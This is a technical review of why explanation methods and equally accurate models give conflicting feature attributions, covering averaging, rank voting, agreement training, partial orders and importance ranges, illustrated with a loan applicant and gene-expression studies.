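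The algebra is correct, but it holds for any T, including a random heatmap, so it cannot show that a true explanation exists or that the methods estimate it. It also compares the mean's error only with the average error of the methods. For example, if T is (1, 0) and two methods give (1, 0) and (0, 1), their squared errors are 0 and 2. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, which is better than the average error of 1 but worse than the first method alone.

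Averaging more methods brings the result closer to T only if they estimate the same quantity and their errors are at least partly independent. Gradients and SHAP estimate different quantities, and the errors of related methods are often strongly correlated. Sarpong and Commey list several pairs of methods that give the same attributions under certain conditions. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation equals the gradient multiplied by the input in ReLU networks without bias terms. If ten methods have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them removes only 18% of the variance of a single method.

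Even when both conditions hold, an equal-weight average can be less accurate than the better method alone. OddSHAP and permutation sampling both estimate Shapley values, but OddSHAP's mean squared error in the earlier health example was about 60 times smaller. If the errors are independent, the equal-weight average of the two estimates has about 15 times the mean squared error of OddSHAP alone.

Rieger and Hansen also compared heatmaps with the regions that people had marked as important in about 90 photographs, though this is only an indirect test of faithfulness. For ResNet-50, the cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) was 0.45 for plain gradients, 0.65 for SmoothGrad and 0.66 for the average of several methods. Averaging only the two best methods raised it to 0.70, so choosing good methods helped more than including many.

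### Averaging as a defence against manipulated images

Combining methods may also make explanations harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen considered an attacker who imperceptibly changed an image so that its heatmap resembled that of another image. The attacker knew the network's weights and the methods in the average, which were plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Over 100 images, the attack raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for the average.

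In another test, the attacker tried to erase all relevance from a square in the middle of the heatmap. The average kept 14% of the original relevance there, while single methods kept 1–6%. Averaging made the attack harder, but the attacker still removed most of the relevance in the square.

The comparison may also favor the average, because the attacks on it changed the images less. The mean squared change was 0.0013, against 0.0027 to 0.0110 for single methods. A smaller change to an image would normally have a smaller effect on its heatmap, although Rieger and Hansen read the smaller changes as more evidence of robustness. Allowing the same amount of change in every attack would make the test fairer.

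The defence assumes that the attacker cannot alter the model. Rieger and Hansen cite earlier work in which attacks on a network's weights carried over to every explanation method considered. Averaging across methods therefore offers little protection against a dishonest developer, and the same is true of averaging over noisy inputs.

### Weighting by accuracy or confidence

A simple average gives the explanation of a poor model or an uncertain prediction as much weight as any other. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiply them by

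(2·AUC − 1)² × (2p − 1)²

AUC measures how well the model separates the two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. p is the predicted probability for the case being explained.

The tests used five types of model and four synthetic datasets, in which three or four of the 20 to 75 features determined the outcome. The explanations came from six methods, including LIME, Shapley values and permutation importance. The ordinary mean identified the right features almost perfectly. The harmonic mean always failed, and averaging the ranks succeeded in only 2 of 20 tests. The weighted function did slightly better than the ordinary mean.

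The accuracy weight can't explain any of this gain, although Banegas-Luna and colleagues credit it with part. Each test combined explanations of a single model, so the weight multiplied every feature's score by the same number and left the order of the features unchanged. The rescaling is a more likely cause.

Weighting by confidence would make a summary of the whole model almost ignore borderline applicants, who may have the most reason to question a decision. The weight is 0.77 for Alice, whose predicted risk was 94%, but 0.01 for an applicant at 55%. Confidence is also a poor guide to how reliable an explanation is, since Alice's SHAP runs conflicted even though the model was confident in its prediction.

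*WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) extended the method to six synthetic datasets and reported that it consistently matched the most reliable single method, which is useful if the user doesn't know in advance which method that is. *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo, 2021) combined permutation importance, SHAP and Integrated Gradients across several models. On synthetic data, the combination's errors in feature importance were 15% lower than those of existing methods.

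All these tests largely avoid correlated features, which are a major source of disagreement in credit data. Banegas-Luna and colleagues generated their features at random, and Rengasamy and colleagues' procedure removes strongly correlated ones before training. With independent features, the interventional and observational versions of SHAP give the same attributions.

### Combining ranks and votes

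Ranks remove the problem of scale but discard the size of the gaps between scores. A common rule is the Borda count, in which each method awards points to features according to their rank. Rules like this have theoretical guarantees if each ranking π is an independent, noisy copy of a true ranking π*, with

P(π | π*) ∝ exp[−γ·d(π, π*)]

Here d is the distance between the two rankings, and a larger γ means less noise.

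Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested several such rules in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), using rankings of image patches from ten methods. They masked the top 20 patches and measured how the network's performance changed. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. The accuracy score is based on correct predictions, and the consistency score is based on changes in the prediction, right or wrong. Lower scores are better for both.

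| Explanation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | DermaMNIST, accuracy | DermaMNIST, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count, all methods | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda count, filtered methods | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The simple average did worse than the best single method on all four scores. The filtered Borda count, which used only a subset of methods whose rankings fit the noise formula, did better than the best single method on all but consistency for ImageNet.

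No one knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues filtered the methods by comparing them with the ensemble's own ranking, which makes the filter somewhat circular. Methods that share a bias will be close to their own consensus and may pass the filter. The main results also don't include a simple average of the filtered methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from voting and how much from dropping poor methods.

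Xu and colleagues also trained models on separate parts of the data and found that this made no meaningful difference. They conclude that a lack of independence matters little in practice. But the experiment only made the models independent. The methods were still related, because eight of the ten pass gradients or similar signals backwards through the network, and these eight can outweigh the two that mask parts of the image.

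In the linear loan example, the result of a majority vote depends on which explanation methods are included. A majority of the gradient, SmoothGrad and SHAP ranks late payments first, but if Integrated Gradients replaces SmoothGrad, the majority ranks the debt ratio first.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Instead of combining conflicting explanations, a developer can train a model that produces fewer conflicts. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a reward for agreement between two methods to the training loss:

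L = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μ·s + (1 − μ)·p]

Here s is the Spearman correlation between the two explanations, p is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores, and λ sets how much agreement matters. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, an evident misprint, since minimizing that loss would reduce agreement.)

Researchers trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, using a loss that encouraged gradients and Integrated Gradients to agree. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, rose from 56% to 79%.

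With λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this acceptable because the networks still outperformed linear models. But on California Housing, the network's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. A linear model reached 81.5%, so the network lost about half its advantage.

They also checked whether agreement came from uninformative explanations. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature appeared in the top five. After training for agreement, the rate usually fell or changed little. For SHAP on California Housing, however, it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, which is a reason to repeat the check on each new dataset.

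Training for agreement made the networks closer to linear. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made networks more linear but barely increased agreement, so linearity alone was not enough. This makes sense because gradients and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even in an exactly linear model.

The explanations from this procedure describe a new model, so they cannot settle a disagreement about the model that refused Alice. A bank could still use the procedure before it deploys its next model.

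### Investigating a disagreement

Some disagreements between explanation methods are informative. In the earlier example where risk stops rising after 1 unit of debt, an applicant with 2 units has a gradient of 0 and an Integrated Gradients score of 1. Together, these values show that debt accounts for the applicant's risk score but that a small repayment would not lower it. Averaging them to 0.5 would hide both facts.

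Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions, such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the choice of assumptions. This is a useful warning against treating every conflict as an error, but it is slightly too strict, because the gradient and Integrated Gradients rest on different assumptions and comparing them still reveals the plateau.

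They propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as log-odds or a probability, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions, which define what it means for a feature to be absent.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks do not explain it.

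Many of Krishna and colleagues' comparisons would stop at the second step, because a gradient has no baseline and SHAP does. The protocol also helps identify when averaging is justified. If two methods estimate the same target and differ only because of sampling error, combining them is much like pooling repeated runs of SHAP, though the more precise method should preferably get more weight.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, apply similar reasoning to claims about stability. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the overlap between the earlier and later heatmaps, where 1 means the highlighted regions are identical.

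| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with one heatmap method and DenseNet201 with the other. Averaging the two methods' scores would put InceptionV3 first, at 0.71 against 0.69, and hide this disagreement. Elangovan and Ting therefore want researchers to name the method in any claim about stability, or to test several. They also recommend networks like DenseNet201, whose stability barely depends on the method. The second recommendation is less convincing, because fine-tuning changes a network, and a faithful heatmap may need to change with it.

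Those who favor consensus can reply that people have to choose an explanation anyway, and often choose badly. In Krishna and colleagues' survey, 14 people had met disagreements between explanations at work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and about a third had no way to resolve the disagreements. A consensus at least reduces the risk of picking the worst method. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that agreement is a useful sanity check, because the choice of method matters less when the methods agree.

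This is a good argument for using several methods to list features to investigate, but it is weaker when someone has a specific question. If Alice asks whether a small repayment would change the decision, the bank can lower her debt in the model's input and check the new prediction, which is more reliable than any average of explanations.

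## Cases in which an average conceals distinct explanations

Suppose a bank trains 100 equally accurate models and explains each model's prediction for the same applicant. Her years of employment get a score of +0.5 in 60 of the models and −0.5 in the other 40. The mean is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 − 0.01), or about 0.49. The standard error is about 0.049, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.196. The bank could report a small positive effect that differs significantly from zero, even though every model's score is at least 0.4 away from the mean.

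The mean would be a better summary if the 100 scores formed a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. The confidence interval would be identical, and about 42 scores would be negative, so counting signs would barely distinguish the two cases. But about 68 scores would lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where the bank's models have none. A histogram would show this difference. The dip test is a more formal check that measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak.

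### Finding groups in long attributions

Histograms are less useful for attributions with hundreds of features, because groups of models may differ in a combination of features and not clearly in any one of them. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Chama Bensmail compares whole attributions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An algorithm called k-means then divides the attributions into two to eight groups. The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For each attribution it is

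(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. Bensmail chooses the number of groups with the highest average silhouette, or a single group if no average reaches 0.15.

The attributions in a single group can be tightly clustered or widely scattered. To distinguish these cases, Bensmail scales every attribution to length 1, averages them and measures the length of the result, called the coherence. This equals the average cosine similarity between the individual attributions and their mean, so it measures how well the mean represents the group. Coherence is 1 if all the attributions are identical, but it can be high even when a small minority differs from the rest. If 97 of 100 attributions were identical and three were exactly reversed, it would still be 0.94.

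The number of groups is also weak evidence by itself. When Bensmail shuffled the labels in a cancer dataset, so that the models could learn nothing useful from the genes, the procedure still found two groups on average. The similarities between attributions were more informative. With the real labels, every pair had a similarity above 0.5, compared with 51% and 67% of pairs in two sets of models trained on shuffled labels.

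### Models with different penalties

The main experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Bensmail split the patients at random 100 times and, on each split, fitted 100 logistic regression models that differed only in regularization, a penalty that shrinks a model's weights towards zero. Each model's explanation was its average attribution over the same 200 held-out patients. The 10,000 models averaged 98.4% accuracy, and accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between those with strong and weak penalties.

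With LIME, the explanations fell into two groups on every split, one for strong penalties and one for weak ones. The average similarity was 0.95 within the first group, 0.88 within the second and 0.83 between them. With SHAP, the explanations usually fell into three groups, but four or five fitted almost as well. Bensmail concludes that the explanations form a continuous path, which k-means merely cuts into pieces. With LIME, most of the change occurred over about three of the six orders of magnitude that the penalties covered.

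The two ends of the path still give a biologist different genes to study. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalized group and in none for the weakly penalized group. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalized group and in 87 for the weakly penalized group. The top-50 lists from the two ends shared about 34 of their 50 genes.

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a classifier of faults in electrical signals. The paper explains one signal using 500 versions of the classifier, with weights drawn from a distribution around a single trained network, and divides the explanations into five groups. All 500 versions classify the signal correctly, but from group to group the attribution moves gradually away from the part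 of the signal that contains the fault. This suggests that these groups, too, may be sections of a continuum. A map of percentiles at each point in time does not reveal the groups because it treats each point separately.

### How the choice of models determines the average

If a population of models contains several explanations, the average depends on the share of models with each one. The bank's mean would change from 0.1 to −0.1 if 40 models had positive scores and 60 had negative ones. Researchers can change these proportions without realizing it when they average explanations from models trained with a range of penalties.

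Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged 100 models, using ten penalties on each of ten splits, and reported the top 50 genes. The table shows the results for different ranges of penalties. C is the inverse of the penalty, so a small C means strong regularization. For each end of the regularization path, the last two columns give the share of genes specific to that end that appeared in the reports, using LIME.

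| Centre of the range (C) | Most similar single model (C) | Strong-penalty genes (11) | Weak-penalty genes (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

The models in the first and last rows differed in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one list of genes over the other. The percentages in the last column are rough because they cover only four genes.

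With a fairly conventional range of C, from 0.01 to 10, the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the model most similar to it, so the average was much closer to a real model than the bank's average of 0.1 was. But HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports, and 43 of the reports combined the genes typical of both ends of the range more fully than any of the 100 models behind them. A biologist who read such a list as one model's explanation would be partly mistaken, even though each gene had the support of at least one model.

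### Sign reversals in a neural network

Bensmail also trained 100 neural networks on each of the 100 splits of the same data, each with a different seed. In 79 splits, SHAP attributions revealed a second group, but it contained only two to seven of the 100 networks. In the most extreme pair, the attributions had a similarity of −0.96, so they were almost exact opposites. The minority's accuracy was 98.6%, against 98.7% for the majority.

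LIME found a single group on every split. The average coherence was 0.93 with both methods, so it does not show that only the SHAP attributions include reversals. Reversals in about three networks out of 100 would shrink the average scores by roughly 6% without changing their signs. This is a much smaller problem than the bank's 60–40 division, but it would still matter to anyone who deployed one of the reversed networks and used the average to explain it.

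The reversals may not reflect any difference in how the networks classify tissue. The network computes one score for "normal" and another for "tumour", and the probability of a tumour depends only on the difference between them. SHAP explained the tumour score, while LIME explained the probability. Suppose that two networks compute these scores from a gene's activity x:

| Network | Normal score | Tumour score | Difference |
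|---|---|---|---|
| First | −x | x | 2x |
| Second | −3x | −x | 2x |

The networks give every patient the same probability, but the slope of the tumour score is +1 in the first network and −1 in the second. Bensmail acknowledges this possibility and does not claim that the reversed networks prefer different classes. Applying SHAP to the difference between the scores would be a simple test, since any reversal caused only by adding the same term to both scores would disappear.

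### Boosted trees with a single explanation

Averaging can also be harmless. Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees on the same splits, again with 100 seeds per split, and each tree used a random 80% of the patients and genes. The models differed, since every split produced at least ten distinct accuracies, but their explanations formed one group on all 100 splits with LIME and on 99 with SHAP. Any two explanations on the same split had a similarity of at least 0.89.

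The coherence with SHAP was 0.99, so the average described nearly every model well. Averaging here smooths out small variations around a shared explanation, as intended. However, the result covers only changes of seed, and different tree depths or learning rates might produce more varied explanations. Similarity over 1,000 genes is also insensitive to individual swaps, so two correlated genes could still swap attributions because of the trees' early splits.

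### Models with no shared explanation

Explanations can also be so scattered that they form neither a tight cluster nor distinct groups. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting resistance to radiotherapy from 22,835 genes in 915 tumours and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes, which is far more than chance would produce but too few for a common explanation. The averaged list shared at most 23 of its 50 genes with any refit, and none of its genes was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

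A control experiment showed that the models caused the disagreement. The Jaccard index between the top-50 lists was 0.89 when Bensmail explained one refit with two separate sets of 40 patients, but 0.11 when two refits were explained with the same 40 patients. The reported average cosine similarity of 0.02 between refits is weaker evidence, because a gene's positive and negative SHAP values tend to cancel when averaged over typical patients, so the direction of the average may be mostly noise.

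### Which random choices cause disagreement

Black and colleagues found that changing the seed usually altered attributions more than leaving out one record. But a seed controls several random choices, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained sets of 100 neural networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), or all three. They used three tabular and two image datasets.

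For each input, the comparison included only networks that predicted the same class and whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best. It measured the overlap between the top k features of each pair of attributions, with k set to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features. This was done for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which hides parts of the input.

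On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, about as low as changing everything at once. Data order and dropout had smaller effects. A researcher who fixes the starting weights and varies only the data order would therefore probably underestimate the disagreement.

The differences between random factors were weaker for images than for tabular data. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely for images because the top 10% of an image contains hundreds of values. The number of values can't explain a higher average overlap, since two random top-10% lists share 10% of their entries on average however many features there are. Their other suggestion, that image networks learn similar visual features from any starting point, is more plausible, but the experiment can't test it because the image and tabular networks had different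 architectures.

Having many accurate models did not mean that they disagreed much. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights left fewer networks within the accuracy tolerance than changing the data order or dropout did, but those networks disagreed more. On the image data, the overlap between explanations hardly changed for tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so a stricter accuracy requirement would not have made the explanations much more alike.

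None of these results shows whether the explanations formed groups. An average overlap of about 50% could mean that every pair of networks shares about half of its top features, or that half of the networks have one list and the other half have a completely different one. A histogram of the pairwise overlaps could distinguish these cases.

### Differences between model classes

A bank may also choose between types of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. It included only cases where all five models predicted the same class, which gave 93,510 pairwise comparisons of SHAP rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The correlation was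 below 0.5 in 35% of all comparisons.

A second experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 49% |
| Neural and linear | 0.51 | 47% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the class of model determines the explanation. This fits trees and linear models fairly well, but the explanations from two neural networks agree barely more than those from a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the paper's account of neural networks is incomplete.

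Averaging attributions over models that rely on different features could hide an important difference. In a census dataset used to predict income, boosted trees usually ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An average of four tree-based models and one logistic regression would give the trees 80% of the weight, and sex might drop out of the top three. Someone auditing the logistic regression for discrimination would want to know that sex was among its top three features.

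The size of the gap between classes is less certain. The study used TreeSHAP on the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP on logistic regression, and the two methods can treat absent features differently. When the study used LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, but LIME may understate the gap because it approximates every model with a linear one.

Thackshanaramana's preferred evidence is a test on 20 datasets, in which the models for each dataset had identical training data. Explanations from boosted trees with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while those from boosted trees and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. But *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless they sample rows or columns. XGBoost, the software used in the test, does neither by default, so the perfect correlation probably comes from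 comparing each model with a copy of itself. The test confirms that the two model classes differ, but it doesn't show that randomness in training is unimportant.

More data may reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) selected three accurate models for each of five datasets and trained them on increasingly large samples. On three of the datasets, the models' SHAP importances agreed more closely as the sample grew. With fewer than 128 records, the explanations varied widely.

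This result is encouraging, but the test favors convergence. The consensus was the average importance from the same models at the largest sample size, so each model was compared partly with its own final result. The comparison also used absolute SHAP values, which hide sign reversals. Even so, Poiret and colleagues found that some models never reached the consensus.

### Checking whether the models really differ

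Different attributions do not prove that models work differently, and this is the main objection to all this evidence. Apicella and colleagues raise it about their own results. The disagreement could also come from the explanation method, the choice of output or correlations between features.

Rerunning the explanation on one model, or on different samples of patients, shows how much of the disagreement arises even when the model stays the same. That amount was small in the radiotherapy example. Applying a second explanation method to the same models also helps identify the cause, provided both methods explain the same output. If groups appear with only one method, as they did for the neural networks, the method or the output is a likely cause.

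Correlated features are harder to rule out as a cause of distinct explanations. Bensmail built an artificial dataset with two interchangeable copies of one signal and trained 50 models on it. The procedure found five groups, although there were only two features to choose between. The first copy received 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% and 5% of the attribution in the five groups. When the task required two independent features, the procedure found only one group.

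A test on the cancer data supported the same conclusion. Bensmail replaced the 1,000 genes with 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of them, and the explanations merged into one group with an average similarity of 0.99. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its original value. This suggests that correlated genes allow the explanations to diverge, but it doesn't prove it, because the replacement also discarded information and changed what the explanations describe.

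The most direct check is to change a feature and compare the models' predictions. The bank could increase the applicant's years of employment by one and rerun all 100 models. If the predicted risk rises in about 60 models and falls in about 40, the average of 0.1 hides a real difference between the models. If the risk moves in the same direction in all of them, the opposite signs probably come from the explanation method or the choice of output. Because SHAP compares the applicant with a background, the bank should also test moving her years of employment towards typical background values.

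The result also depends on which features change together. The outputs of the earlier models, 3x and 6z − 3x, move in opposite directions when x changes alone, but identically when x and z change by the same amount. If x and z are two records of the same debt, applicants cannot change one without the other, so the reversed sign makes no practical difference to them.

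## Reporting disagreement between models instead of a single average

When equally accurate models give different explanations for a decision, a bank can report only the findings that all of them support, or show how much their attribution scores vary. Either way, it has to decide which models are accurate enough to include, and the reader may get much less than a full ranking of the features.

### Statements that hold for every good model

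Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep only the statements about an attribution that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. They first check that all the models put the applicant's prediction on the same side of the background average, since SHAP explains the difference between the prediction and that average. They then keep a feature in the explanation only if its score has the same sign in every model. They rank one remaining feature above another only if its score is larger in absolute value in every model. This gives a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unranked.

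Suppose a bank has three models, and all of them give Alice an above-average risk of default.

| Model | Error rate | Late payments | Debt ratio | Loan duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.0% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 15.4% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 15.9% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean | | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The mean ranks the debt ratio above loan duration. If the bank accepts error rates up to 16%, however, the set includes model C, which ranks them the other way round. The partial order then places late payments above the other two features but does not rank those two against each other. With a limit of 15.5%, the set excludes C, and the partial order ranks all three features.

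A looser limit can admit more models, so it may remove statements that hold for every model, but it can't add any. Suppose a limit of 17% admits a fourth model with scores of 0.30 for late payments, 0.35 for the debt ratio and −0.05 for loan duration. The sign for loan duration now varies between models, and late payments no longer rank above the debt ratio in all of them. The bank could say only that late payments and the debt ratio both raise Alice's predicted risk.

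Requiring unanimity avoids the contradictions that a majority rule can produce. Suppose one model ranks the features late payments, debt ratio, duration; a second ranks them debt ratio, duration, late payments; and a third ranks them duration, late payments, debt ratio. Two of the three models then place late payments above debt ratio, two place debt ratio above duration, and two place duration above late payments.

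The drawback is that one dissenting model in 1,000 is enough to remove a statement. Laberge and colleagues accept this because the dissenter is still a good model by the bank's own standard. That is reasonable for a claim about what accurate models must have in common, but the partial order also discards agreement among the other 999, which is useful for describing what accurate models typically do.

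### Checking infinitely many models

A Rashomon set usually contains far too many models to compare one by one. For linear and additive regression, Laberge and colleagues avoid this with a formula. The models whose mean squared error is within the tolerance form an ellipsoid around the least-squares fit, and a SHAP score is a linear function of the model's weights. Across the whole set, any score, or any difference between two scores, therefore runs over the range

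value in the best-fitting model ± c·√(extra error allowed)

where c depends on the data and on the statement. The statement survives as long as this range stays on one side of zero. If two scores differ by 0.3 in the best-fitting model and c is 1, their order holds until the extra error reaches 0.09. Quadrupling the extra error doubles the width of the range.

The same approach works for kernel ridge regression, which is more flexible, with Integrated Gradients as the attribution method. For random forests, the researchers train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least m of them. A feature's lowest possible score is the average of its m lowest scores across trees, so finding it only requires sorting the scores. Explaining the predictions of 1,000 trees for 2,000 people took about an hour. The method does not cover neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to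 estimate realistically.

They choose the tolerance by plotting it against the share of possible statements that remain and looking for a bend in the curve. They acknowledge that no value is clearly correct.

### Experiments with partial orders

The researchers trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, had identical effects. They then explained a prediction for which both features had the same value. The average SHAP scores were 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂, although both scores are about 4.5 under the true function. Four networks ranked x₂ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x₁ higher. The partial order correctly left the two features unranked.

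This success depended partly on luck. If five networks each ranked two equal features at random, all five would agree one time in 16, and the partial order would then include a false ranking. Agreement among a few trained models is much weaker evidence than agreement across a whole Rashomon set.

In a test on house prices, the researchers accepted models with errors up to about $200 above the minimum, which is tiny for houses priced between $50,000 and $500,000. Yet the accepted models' predictions for the cheapest house, priced at $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. The best-fitting model gave the house's lack of a garage a clearly negative score, but the sign varied across the accepted models, so this feature was dropped. The models could also agree and still be wrong. For a house priced at $466,000, they all ranked overall quality first, but they all underestimated the price by at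 least $51,000.

Laberge and colleagues also trained kernel models to imitate the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black man who had no prior offences and a COMPAS score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man who had three priors and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the gap. But race had a negative attribution in some models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, so they left race out of the explanation. Age was the most important feature in every model.

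Race is absent from this explanation because the models disagreed about it, so its absence doesn't show that race played no part. Laberge and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a fact about COMPAS, which uses 137 factors, whereas their models used seven features.

They were less cautious with a census dataset used to predict income. They included all forests with at least 798 of 1,000 trees, which allowed an error rate about three percentage points above the best, and 54% of the possible statements held across these forests. One woman earned more than $50,000, but the forests gave this a probability of only 4–20%. Her gender had a score close to zero in every forest. The paper suggests that a company could argue in court that there was no chance any of its models relied on gender.

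This claim is too strong, because any two of these forests share at least 596 trees and so are much more alike than accurate models trained separately would be. A model could also use gender indirectly through the relationship feature, which includes the categories "husband" and "wife".

### The lack of a ground truth

Laberge and colleagues also give a more general reason for caution, which is that no outcome in the data shows which way of combining models' attributions is better. With predictions, by contrast, a bank can check whether its models' mean or their majority vote better predicts actual defaults.

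The partial order provably contains only statements that the usual averages would also support. If a feature's score has a constant sign and is larger than another feature's in every model, its average score and average rank are also larger. This holds for attributions that are linear in the model, provided all the averaged models are in the Rashomon set.

They conclude that this removes the need for quantitative comparisons with the averages, which does not follow, because a method that made no statements would also never contradict an average. A bank would still want to know how often the surviving statements are true and whether the discarded ones were useful.

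A ground truth is also sometimes available. Repeated SHAP runs on one model estimate a well-defined quantity, and simulations can supply a feature's true importance, as in Paillard and colleagues' tests.

### Importance ranges

Other methods summarize how much models rely on a feature across a whole dataset. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

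error after shuffling the feature / error before shuffling

Disagreement between models can be reported as the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a tolerance of a reference model's. Reliance is a model's error after the feature is shuffled divided by its error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. If the highest value is low, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every accurate model of that type relies heavily on the feature.

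Redundant features give very wide ranges. Suppose income and the debt ratio always have the same value, which has variance 1, and the outcome equals that value plus noise of variance 1. A model that puts weight w on income and 1 − w on the debt ratio is equally accurate for any w, and its reliance on income is 1 + 2w². This reliance is 1 at w = 0, 3 at w = 1 and 9 at w = 2, and it has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the weights. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among records that match on the other features. In this example, it would equal 1 for every model.

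They prove that if losses are bounded, the true range is unlikely to extend far beyond the estimated one. For sufficiently simple types of model, they can also limit how much the estimate exaggerates the range. The guaranteed intervals are too wide to use in practice, so they use bootstrap intervals instead. In simulations where linear models approximated a mildly curved relationship, these intervals contained the true function's reliance at least 95% of the time, even with enough curvature that intervals based on single fitted models began to fail. However, they were two to four times as wide as the single-model intervals, and they also failed when the curvature was strong.

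Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores for 3,373 defendants. Among accurate models of the chosen type, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, meaning that shuffling these variables raised a model's error by at most 56%. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Unlike the partial order, the range puts an upper limit on how much these models can rely on race. Extending that limit to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one accurate model of this type relies on race and sex, or on stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does.

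The paper gives procedures for computing these ranges for linear and kernel models. It leaves neural networks as an open problem.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The range of a feature's importance across good models can change a lot when the data changes slightly. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples of an artificial dataset of 124 records and found all the good models for each one. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not need it. In another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made it look essential.

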